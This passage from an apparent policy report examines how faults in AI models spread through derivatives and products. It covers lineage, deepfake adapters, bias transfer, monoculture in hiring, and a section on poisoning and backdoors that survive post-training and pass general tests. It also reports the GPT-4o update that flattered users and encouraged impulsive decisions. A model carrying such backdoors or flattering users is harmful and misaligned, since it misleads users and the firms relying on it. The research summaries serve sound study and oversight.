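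Some lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations. If 95% of developers named the parent model correctly, the record would be complete for 77% of lines with five links but only 13% of lines with 40. Laufer and colleagues can count only the links that developers recorded, so the real families are probably larger, and some trees that appear separate must belong together.

Derivatives often lose other clues to their origin. A model's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's, and roughly 30% of derivatives have documentation that mentions automatic generation. In about 15% of the recorded links, the licence changed between parent and child, often from a restrictive one to a permissive one. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, yet derivatives often carry a licence with no such term.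 These changes remove a clue that would have led the next user back to Google, and some may breach the original terms.

Merged models make reach hard to count even when the records are complete. If someone combines Heron with another model and 10,000 people use the result, it makes sense to add all 10,000 to the reach of both. But if Heron's parameters had a weight of only 2% in the merged model, Heron may have no effect on most of the output those people see. A rule would need to set a minimum weight for counting users, and there is no obvious value to choose.

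### Thousands of deepfake models

For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt searched Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, for image models that people had altered to produce pictures of a particular real person. They found almost 35,000, mostly on Civitai. These had been downloaded about 15 million times since November 2022, or roughly 430 times each on average. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

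Hawkins and colleagues also looked more closely at two families of image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux. After excluding rarely used models and plain copies, they had 15,349 models to label by hand, 10,991 labelled as Stable Diffusion and 4,358 as Flux. Not all of these were deepfake models. In a detailed analysis of 2,000 that were, 96% targeted women, with no sign that the women had consented. The descriptions of many suggested that their makers intended them for sexual images, which the sites' terms prohibit. Hawkins and colleagues judged this from names, tags and descriptions and, for ethical reasons, did not generate any images.

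There are so many because they are easy to make. Most are adapters made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Training one can take as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes, and a consumer-grade computer with 24 GB of graphics memory.

Counting adapter downloads can overstate or understate a base model's reach. An adapter does nothing without its base model. If every download were credited to the base model, a person who downloaded one copy of Stable Diffusion and 50 adapters would be counted as 51 users. The count can also be too low, because the search covered only public models, and Hawkins and colleagues expect that people share many more in private groups.

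The download count is also a poor measure of harm. An adapter depicting a celebrity may have thousands of downloads, but one depicting a schoolteacher can harm her after a single download by someone who knows her, because that person can then make as many pictures as they like. The teacher, like Ines, would not be counted in the model's reach even if every download were counted.

### Testing whether one model derives from another

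When the labels are missing or false, comparing the models may still show that they are related. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that compares their outputs. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a derivative should still give many of the same outputs as its parent.

No fixed level of agreement between two models' outputs, such as 20%, can reliably show that one was derived from the other. Any two competent models will complete "The capital of France is" in the same way, and a derivative's agreement with its parent depends on how heavily someone has retrained it and for what task. The test therefore compares the suspect model with several unrelated control models as well as with the supposed parent. It finds a derivation only if the suspect agrees with the parent significantly more often than with the closest control.

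Suppose an investigator thinks that a model called Osprey is a copy of Heron, and gives 1,000 prompts to Osprey, Heron and five controls.

- If Osprey agrees with Heron on 620 prompts and with the closest control on 480, the gap is 14 percentage points. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a billion tries.
- If it agrees with Heron on 500 and the closest control on 480, chance would produce the gap nearly one time in five, and the investigator should draw no conclusion.

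That probability is the *p*-value. Because the investigator compares Heron with several controls at once, the test uses multiple hypothesis testing, a set of methods that limit the overall risk of a false finding. A result like the second one does not prove that Osprey is independent, because its developer may have retrained it enough to hide the resemblance.

The controls need to be chosen carefully, because if Osprey and Heron both specialise in Dutch law and the controls do not, the two will agree unusually often even if they are unrelated. Agreement also doesn't show which model came from the other, since Osprey matches Heron exactly as often as Heron matches Osprey. Heron could have come from Osprey, or both could have come from a third model. Training a new model on Heron's answers might also produce a strong resemblance without copying any parameters. Release dates and some knowledge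 of how each developer works would help to rule out these explanations.

False alarms would also be a serious problem if a regulator tested every model. If 10,000 of the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face derived from Heron, a test that found all of them but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce 18,500 false matches, nearly two for every real one. Such a test is much better suited to checking a particular suspicion, for example when a company sells a model as its own and a competitor doubts the claim.

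The test needs only a model's outputs, so in principle it could also identify the model inside a commercial product. It should work best on a chatbot that passes on the model's words unchanged. Instructions, filters or a second model in the product would alter the text. Siftwell's hiring tool produces only a ranked list of applicants, which leaves almost nothing to compare. The AI Office would therefore do better to ask Siftwell which model it uses.

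## How a fault in one model reaches the products built on it

If Siftwell tells the AI Office that its hiring tool contains Heron, the Office still has to find out which of Heron's faults the tool shares. A fault can travel from a model to products in five main ways:

- a product inherits the model's behaviour, such as a bias against some job applicants;
- it inherits a hidden weakness, left by tampered training data or an unsafe file;
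- another model picks up the fault by training on the first model's outputs;
- an update changes the model inside products that people already use;
- the model goes offline, and products that depend on it stop working.

### Bias before and after adaptation

Language models learn stereotypes from the text they train on. Researchers disagree about how much of this bias remains after another firm adapts the model to a particular job.

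Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this on RoBERTa, a small language model by today's standards. They fine-tuned it to guess people's occupations from online biographies and, separately, to spot toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. For the occupation task, they measured how strongly the base model linked "he" or "she" to each occupation, and whether the finished classifier recognised female surgeons, for example, as often as male ones.

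Next they altered the base model. In some trials they used an algorithm to reduce its stereotypes, in others they added random noise to its parameters, and in the rest they skipped the original training. These changes should have altered the classifier's bias a great deal if it had inherited that bias from the base model, but they made little difference. However much debiasing the researchers applied, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he".

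The fine-tuning data mattered much more than the base model's bias. In the biography task, reducing the base model's bias by as much as the algorithm had for nurses was associated with a 0.5% change in the ratio between the classifier's success rates for "she" and "he" biographies. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% change. The difference was smaller in the toxicity task, where the base model had a more noticeable effect.

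A downstream firm may still find the problem hard to fix. When Steed and colleagues rebalanced the biographies so that each occupation had equal numbers of "he" and "she", the bias hardly changed. They attribute this to remaining differences in the wording of the biographies.

Many firms adapt a model by prompting alone, without fine-tuning it. They write instructions and perhaps a few examples for the model, and its parameters stay the same. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, studied prompting in four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families. They used sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which occupation the pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was male, first from the model's raw next-word probabilities and then with a multiple-choice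 prompt.

The two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. The same occupations therefore stayed skewed in the same direction, but the size of the bias could change. A simple prompt cut the average bias from 22% to 10% in the largest Llama model and from 37% to 28% in the smaller one. The correlation was much weaker for some other traits. For nationality, which is closest to Ines's case, it was as low as 0.42 in at least one comparison.

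Instructions to avoid bias worked unevenly. One method cut the smaller Llama model's bias from about 28% to 6% but barely changed the pattern of bias in Mistral and Falcon. Apple's earlier study, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024), also found a strong correlation between the pre-trained models' bias and their bias when prompted to be fair.

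Sivakumar and colleagues claim only a correlation, and a strong one is not very surprising when prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Their results are compatible with those of Steed and colleagues, because fine-tuning does change the parameters, using new data that can overwrite old biases or introduce new ones. If Siftwell only prompts Heron, its tool will probably keep much of Heron's bias. If it trains Heron on 100,000 old CVs, the hiring decisions recorded with them may matter more than Heron's original bias. This second prediction is less certain, because light fine-tuning of a very large model may overwrite less than Steed and colleagues' training did in RoBERTa.

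### Poisoned data and unsafe files

Developers collect much of their training text from the web, where anyone can publish. Poisoning means planting text there so that a model trained on it will misbehave. If the model misbehaves only in particular circumstances, researchers say it has a backdoor.

After the first long phase of training, a developer puts a model through post-training, which turns it into a helpful assistant and teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. Post-training may not remove the effects of earlier poisoning. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested four kinds of poisoning on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and three still had measurable effects after post-training. The fourth, which was meant to get round the model's safety training, did not persist. One of the kinds that persisted changed the answers that all users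 received, for example by making the model prefer one brand of printer. A fault like that could reach every product that uses the model to give advice.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) suggests that further training on clean data may eventually remove backdoors in some settings, but its experiments did not include realistic post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did include it, and the backdoors survived, more often in the larger models tested. The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on tests of general ability, so a customer like Siftwell could not discover the problem with such tests.

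The largest model in Hu and colleagues' experiments had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have. The experiments covered the developer's own post-training, not the extra training a downstream firm might add. Still, Siftwell would be unwise to count on training with a batch of CVs to remove a backdoor that general post-training had left in place.

A model can also be unsafe regardless of what it has learned, because some file formats can contain hidden code that runs when someone opens the model. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security scanner had flagged for this or related problems. Developers had referred to 3,757 of them in the public code of 5,040 projects. Some of this use is harmless, since the most frequently mentioned model exists only for automated software tests.

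Developers had built 419 further models on 136 of the flagged ones, and the scanner had also flagged 43 of these derivatives, or about 10%. The true share may be higher because the scanner had not checked every derivative. Most of the 24 derivatives of one popular text classifier had no scan. Only four of the 24 had moved to a safer file format, although a public warning about the original was available.

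A file flaw is easier to fix than a backdoor, because a developer can save the same parameters in a safer format without retraining the model. But the warning appears on the original model's page, where people who use a copy have no particular reason to look. Nguyen and colleagues also looked for recurring patterns in how 817 projects used flagged models, and found no sign of code that checked where a model came from or made it safe before use.

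### Training on another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. This is a common way to make a small, cheap model that performs almost as well as a large one. The student can learn from text the teacher generates or from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word.

A student model can learn faults that are visible in its training data. If Heron gives low scores to applicants with foreign diplomas, and another developer trains a model on those scores, the new model will learn to do the same. The developer might notice this and remove the bad examples. In 2025, however, Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can also pass to a student through data that appears unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning.

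*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises a well-known experiment in which researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls and then had it generate lists of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. Later versions of the experiment discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and punctuation, so there is no mention of an animal for a person or a filter to find.

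Cloud and colleagues found that the student picked up the teacher's behaviour when both came from the same base model, but not when they started from different random parameters. Their mathematical explanation is that when the two start from the same parameters, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs moves its parameters in the same general direction as the teacher's. The student's behaviour can therefore become more like the teacher's even on subjects the training data did not cover.

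*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more specific mechanism. An instruction to love cats shifts the numbers inside the teacher model in a consistent direction as it processes text, and the student learns nearly the same shift. When the researchers removed that shift from the teacher, the numbers it produced no longer passed on the preference. Shifting an unrelated model, OLMo, towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had produced with the same trait, which helps explain why preferences rarely pass between different models.

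But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) report in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared base is not strictly necessary. They ran thousands of trials on small models, varying what teacher and student had in common. In each case they counted how many students preferred the target animal more strongly than every student in a control group. The last column gives the typical increase in those students' probability of naming the animal.

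| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Neither starting parameters nor order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Not even the same architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can pass between unrelated models, but far more weakly than between models that share a base. This matters most for open-weight models, because all the derivatives of one model share a base. Traits therefore pass most easily in cases such as a developer training one version of Llama on the outputs of another.

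It is unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they retrained all of a model's parameters instead of adding a small adapter. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals when those instructions matched the ones from its training, but in only 13% when the researchers left them out. The original model had done so in 9%. Tang and colleagues did get transfer after retraining all the parameters, but in a model with only 160 million parameters.

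The trait may also change as it passes from teacher to student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* found that what passes on is mostly the subject, such as cats, and that it makes little difference whether the teacher loves or hates them. A developer could therefore not predict the student's attitude from the teacher's. But most of these experiments concern favourite animals, and for now the ordinary copying of visible mistakes is probably the larger risk. For example, a firm that distils Heron without checking its scores can reproduce its treatment of foreign diplomas without any subliminal effect.

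### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The channels described so far take effect when someone builds a product or trains a model. An update to the underlying model can also change a product that has worked well for months, even if the product's owner does nothing.

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

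OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to like agreement. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and decided to rely on the test and trial results. OpenAI also expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update prominently.

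By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

It is less clear how far the fault spread beyond ChatGPT. OpenAI's two statements discuss only the chatbot and identify no affected API customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reported that one model name in the API, "chatgpt-4o-latest", always pointed to the newest version in ChatGPT. Firms using this name probably received the flattering model, then the old one again after the rollback. Firms using a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, should have noticed no change.

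The Sunday fix would not have helped API customers, because they write their own system prompts. If Siftwell had been using the newest version, it would have had to wait for the rollback or fix the problem itself, perhaps without knowing that the model had changed.

Choosing a dated version is therefore a good defence against a bad update, but Siftwell would also miss every good update until it switched, including a correction for the fault that harmed Ines. A careful firm would test each new version on its own cases before switching, which takes time and staff that a small company may not have.

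### When a model goes offline

A product that sends every request to a model on someone else's computers stops working when that model becomes unavailable. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API were largely unavailable for about four hours, although nothing was wrong with the models. Engineers had installed monitoring software that overloaded the system managing the company's servers.

A government can also take a model offline. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security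 risks*).

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone (AsiaOne, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026), presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. The company complained that the order did not specify the security concerns and called the matter a "misunderstanding" (AP, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The models returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks later.

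There is little public evidence of how this affected firms that had built on the two models. The damage was probably limited, because Anthropic had released them only on the Tuesday of the same week and had restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of customers. Few firms could have moved an important product to either model in three days, and those that had could go back to an older one. The damage could have been much worse if the same order had covered a model that thousands of products had used for a year.

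The episode shows how quickly a model can disappear from the European market without any European decision. If the Commission itself ordered the withdrawal of a dangerous model, that would also cut off every product that depends on it, including those in which the model was doing no harm. The disruption would be greater the more widely firms used the model.

Firms can protect themselves by keeping a second model ready. Switching usually takes more than changing a name in the software, because instructions written for one model may work badly with another. If thousands of firms switched to the same backup at once, it could run short of computing capacity and fail too, so that one failure would help cause the next, as in a banking crisis.

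### Which copies a repair reaches

| Channel | How fast products are affected | What reverses it | Whether the developer's repair reaches every copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited behaviour | As each firm builds on the model | Retraining the model, or changes by the downstream firm | Only copies that move to the new version |
| Hidden weakness | The same, though it may go unnoticed for months | Replacing the model or its file | Only copies that someone replaces |
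| Training on outputs | With the student's next training run | Retraining the student | No, because the student is a separate model |
| Sudden update | Within hours or days | Restoring the old version | Every product that follows the newest version |
| Loss of service | At once | Restoring the service | Every product that uses the service |

The faults that spread fastest are generally the easiest to reverse, because the developer can undo them through the same central control that spread them. OpenAI changed the model for hundreds of millions of people in two days and changed it back in about one day. A bias spreads more slowly, as one firm after another adopts the model, and each of those firms may have to act before the bias disappears.

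Fixing a fault does not undo the harm it has caused. If an update made Siftwell's tool reject good applicants for five days, rolling it back would not get those applicants interviews. The employer would have to find out which applicants the tool ranked in that period and review them again, so it would need records of which version handled each case.

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot repair their copies for them. Suppose Aldermoor had published Heron as an open-weight model and now releases a corrected version. Each person with a copy has to hear about the new version, download it and test it. Anyone who has fine-tuned the old version also has to repeat that work, and an adapter made for the old parameters may not work with the new ones.

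The repair reaches fewer models with each generation. If 60% of developers rebuild their models whenever the parent model improves, the repair reaches 60% of Heron's direct derivatives, 36% of the next generation and 13% of the fourth. In Nguyen and colleagues' example, four of 24 derivatives (17%) had moved to the safer format. If the same share held at the next step, fewer than 3% of the second generation would be safe. One example can't establish a general rate, but even at 60%, most derivatives beyond the first generation would keep the original fault.

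The Commission's power to order a recall would do little to change this. Aldermoor could delete Heron from Hugging Face and warn the developers it knows about, but it cannot remove copies that other people have already downloaded. Deleting the original might make matters worse if that also removed the page carrying the warning.

On the other hand, people who run their own copies are safe from the two fastest channels, because no one else can change their model overnight or switch it off. If Wren's developer went out of business tomorrow, hospitals that run the model on their own computers could keep using it. But if Wren overlooked signs of sepsis, their copies would keep overlooking them until someone installed a corrected version.

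## Correlated errors when many organisations rely on one model

If every hospital that uses Wren overlooks the same signs of sepsis, a patient with those signs gains nothing from a second opinion at another of these hospitals. Because the hospitals' errors coincide, the harm can be severe even when each hospital's own error rate looks acceptable.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term is an analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy every field of the same crop. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widen the term to include similar systems that share parts, such as training data or a foundation model.

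### Five employers and 10,000 applicants

Suppose 10,000 qualified people each apply to the same five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the employers' errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a given person is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, so about three people get no interview. If all five employers use the same tool in the same way, they reject the same 2,000 people.

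No employer can tell from its own records which of these is happening, because it wrongly rejects 2,000 people in both cases. The average number of wrong rejections per applicant is also the same, at one. Only someone who can follow applicants from one employer to the next can see the difference.

Bommasani and colleagues measure it with a ratio:

H = (share of people whom every system fails) ÷ (product of the systems' separate failure rates)

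The denominator is the share that independent errors would produce. An H of 1 means that the systems fail the same people as often as chance would predict. For the five employers with identical errors, H is 20% divided by 0.032%, or 625.

The ratio is hard to compare between industries. If each employer wrongly rejected half of all qualified applicants, identical errors would leave 5,000 people rejected by every employer, yet H would be only 16. A regulator therefore also needs to know the share of qualified applicants whom every employer rejects.

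H can also be high when the employers have no technology in common. Suppose a fifth of applicants have unusual CVs, and every system wrongly rejects 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. The overall error rate is still 20%. Five unrelated systems that err independently within each group would still reject 6.6% of applicants everywhere, about 205 times the share that the formula predicts.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

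Kleinberg and Raghavan asked whether monoculture could also hurt the employers. Their model has two firms with one vacancy each. Each candidate is worth the same to both firms, but the firms have only imperfect rankings of the candidates. Each firm can use its own reviewers or buy a more accurate algorithm. The two firms' reviewers err independently, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available, and candidates accept any offer.

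Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however good the reviewers are, there is some better algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt even though they would hire better people without it. The result needs two further conditions. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must on average be better than its second. The firm that hires second must also be better off when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

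A simplified example shows how this can happen. Anna and Bram are equally good candidates, and Carl is unsuitable. A firm's own reviewers rank Carl last 60% of the time, second 30% of the time and first 10% of the time. The algorithm never ranks him first, but ranks him second 34% of the time.

| Who ranks the candidates | First firm hires Carl | Second firm hires Carl | One of them hires Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
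| Each firm's own reviewers | 10% | 22.5% | 32.5% |
| The shared algorithm | 0% | 34% | 34% |

When both firms use the shared algorithm, the second to hire has to take the second choice from the same ranking, whereas its own reviewers would have given it a fresh opinion. Yet a firm does not gain by being the only one to return to its reviewers. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm hires Carl 17% of the time with the algorithm and 17.5% of the time with its own reviewers, averaged over the order of hiring. If its rival uses reviewers, the algorithm is better by a wide margin.

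The loss in this example is small and occurs only if the algorithm ranks Carl second between 32.5% and 35% of the time. Below that range, sharing the algorithm would be an improvement. Above it, a firm whose rival had bought the algorithm would do better to keep its reviewers. The theorem proves that a better tool can make hiring worse, but not that it usually does. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. "Welfare" in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model means the quality of the people hired, so their theorem does not cover how applicants fare.

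### Different models, same mistakes

Buying from different vendors should make errors more independent. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, provided early evidence that it does so only partly. They used an audit of commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, which recognised facial expressions, spoken commands or the sentiment of a text. On all eleven datasets, the three competing systems failed together more often than independence would predict. These are the figures for two of the speech datasets:

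| Dataset | Failure rates of the three systems | All three fail | Expected if independent | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 4.9 |
| FLUENT | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | 0.004% | About 260 |

In both cases, the other two systems repeated more than half of the best system's errors. The ratio for FLUENT is much larger mostly because three accurate systems would rarely fail together by chance.

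Better systems did little to help the worst-served people. When one company's system improved from one year to the next, cases that both competitors got wrong made up 27% of what it could have fixed but only 10% of the improvement. In one of Amazon's updates, none of the 303 corrected cases was one that both competitors got wrong.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 language models. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On another it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, as did more accurate models in general, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and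 one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement of a direct link between them.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and 20 language models. Every firm advertised the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all the firms used the same model, they would interview the same people, and 75% of applicants would get no interview. With 20 firms using 20 different models, about 20% still got none. If each firm had chosen at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the 20% were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of these rejections were errors.

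The simulation partly supports a reach criterion, since moving from one model to many removed most of the exclusion. But a regulator that counted each model's users separately would find 20 models with one employer each, and no popular model to investigate, even though a fifth of applicants were excluded. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) adds that correlated biases in language models lead to unequal rates of exclusion in hiring.

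Kim and colleagues' hiring test used models from around 2024, but a newer test also found correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. A firm that asks several models and trusts the majority may therefore get less protection against errors than it expects.

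However, models can make the same errors because a question is hard or a CV is unusual. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards with a baseline that allows for each question's difficulty. Much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Some correlation remained on the leaderboard of mostly open-weight models, where models clustered more by developer and family than by skill.

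The adjustment has its own weakness. Researchers have to estimate a question's difficulty from the models' answers, so a question can look hard just because the models share a blind spot. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess correlation, but it appeared once they added models from other companies. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any correlation.

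The right baseline depends on the purpose. Toups and colleagues deliberately made no allowance for difficulty, since what is hard for one kind of system may be easy for another or for a person. That is reasonable for counting the people whom every system fails. A regulator deciding whether to treat a model more strictly because many firms use it needs to know how much sharing the model adds to that count. That estimate must make some allowance for difficulty.

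### Four million real applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the first large set of real decisions that one vendor's algorithms made for many employers. The vendor, pymetrics, had applicants play online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The algorithms recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, which usually meant rejection.

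Among people who applied for four positions, the algorithms rejected 10% from all four. If the decisions had been independent, with each position rejecting applicants at the average rate, about 3% would have been rejected from all four. This comparison is rough because some positions are harder to get than others, but the observed rate was also significantly higher than the researchers' baseline, which accounts for those differences. Among people who applied for exactly ten positions, the algorithms rejected 4% from all ten, though this was only about 21 of 522 people.

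For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. The share of applicants whom every firm rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on who was weak. Without a measure of how good the real applicants were, we also cannot tell how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

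Combined figures can hide harm as well as reveal it. Across all positions, the algorithms recommended Black applicants at 84% of the rate of the most favoured group. American regulators may investigate when this ratio is below 80%, and it was significantly below that level in 10.6% of individual positions. An inspector therefore needs both the results for each employer and the records that link applicants across employers. A single vendor may hold both, but if five vendors each build a hiring tool on Heron, probably nobody holds both for all five tools.

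### Fixed numbers of jobs and local data

Whether a shared screening model leaves more people without work depends on how many jobs firms still fill after using it. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, assume that firms fill a fixed number of jobs, so with 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten applicants are left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90.

In their model, a shared algorithm even benefits applicants on average. Anyone who scores above the bar gets an offer from every firm and can take the job they like best. With independent evaluations, people get fewer offers and more often settle for a lower choice. They also gain more by sending many applications, which favours those with the time and money to do so. Kim and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation, where sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as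 likely to get a job when firms ranked people at random, but only twice as likely when they all used the same model.

Sharing an algorithm harms the firms and some of the strongest candidates. Peng and Garg find that when many firms evaluate candidates independently and extreme errors are rare, almost only the best people get jobs, because a good candidate needs just one firm to recognise their quality. If the firms share an algorithm that underrates a good candidate, they all underrate that person.

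Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, build on this to argue that the usual objection about exclusion fails. Their point holds for jobs and university places, where the number of places is fixed, but many decisions have no such limit. When Wren misses a case of sepsis, no other patient gets the diagnosis instead. If banks share a model that wrongly flags a customer as a fraudster, nobody else gains the account. In such cases, coinciding errors harm people who have nowhere else to go, with no offsetting benefit to anyone else.

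Hedden and Raghavan also note that a shared algorithm can pool many opinions. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms picked better people when they all used the average of their independent estimates than when each used its own. They doubt that this is practical, and the Colombian law test shows that pooling may achieve little when the errors are not independent.

Hedden and Raghavan are most convinced by the objection that relying on one model limits learning. If no employer interviews people with certain qualifications, no data will ever show that those people do the job well. In their simulations, society identified the better of two options more often when groups learned separately than when everyone learned from the same record.

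Firms that share a foundation model need not make the same decisions, because they can adapt it. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues expected tools built on one foundation model to fail the same people, but their experiments gave mixed results. Outcomes were more alike when developers trained only a small final layer on top of the model than when they fine-tuned the whole model. Data from the vendor pymetrics also suggest that training on local data makes outcomes less alike. Pymetrics trained its algorithms on each client's own employees, and when researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of these algorithms, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52.

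Changing the prompt probably adds less variety. Kim and colleagues cite research in which a model's outputs remained similar across different prompts and randomness settings. In experiments by Sivakumar and colleagues, prompting left biases largely in place. Five employers who give Heron their own instructions may therefore still reject many of the same people.

### Leaving some decisions to chance

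Employers could also break up the pattern deliberately by using weighted lotteries, in which stronger candidates have a better chance but weaker ones still have some. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) propose such lotteries in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who argued that fairness requires giving people with equal claims equal chances, and that a slightly weaker claim should not reduce someone's chance to zero. They add that a model's scores are uncertain, so a strict cut-off treats tiny differences as if they were real.

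In one version, an employer with 240 applicants and 60 interviews would interview the top 30 applicants and fill the other 30 places by a weighted lottery among those ranked 31st to 90th. If five employers have the same ranking and don't use a lottery, the person ranked 75th gets no interview at any of them. If the lottery gives that person a roughly even chance at each employer, the probability of missing all five falls to about 3%. The people ranked 31st to 60th are worse off, since they would otherwise have been certain of an interview.

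In a simulation by Jain and colleagues, a lottery of this kind reduced the selected people's expected success by about 2% and the share of people rejected by every decision-maker by more than 20%. On Swiss unemployment data, the lottery was 0.8% worse at directing help to people who would stay unemployed for at least a year.

The lottery would not help Ines, whom the tool ranked 212th. Jain and colleagues tested another version of the lottery for people unlike most of those in the training data, about whom predictions are least reliable. It pools the places that these people would have won and draws lots among the whole group. But in the Swiss data the group included 20% of people and would have won only 1% to 3% of places. At the Ghent company, about 48 applicants would draw lots for one or two interviews. Correcting how Heron treats foreign qualifications would help Ines far more.

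Lotteries also suit only some decisions. Hedden and Raghavan question whether fairness requires them when one candidate is better qualified. Jain and colleagues themselves reject lotteries for criminal trials, where each defendant is entitled to a judgment on the facts. The same reasoning rules them out for Wren, since every patient with sepsis should get treatment.

### When every fund sells at once

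Financial regulators worry about shared models because investors who act alike, a behaviour known as herding, can move a whole market. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues note that Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, raised a similar concern about AI in finance. Lending provides a precedent. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who wrote that "the converging methods of credit assessment failed spectacularly" when economic conditions changed.

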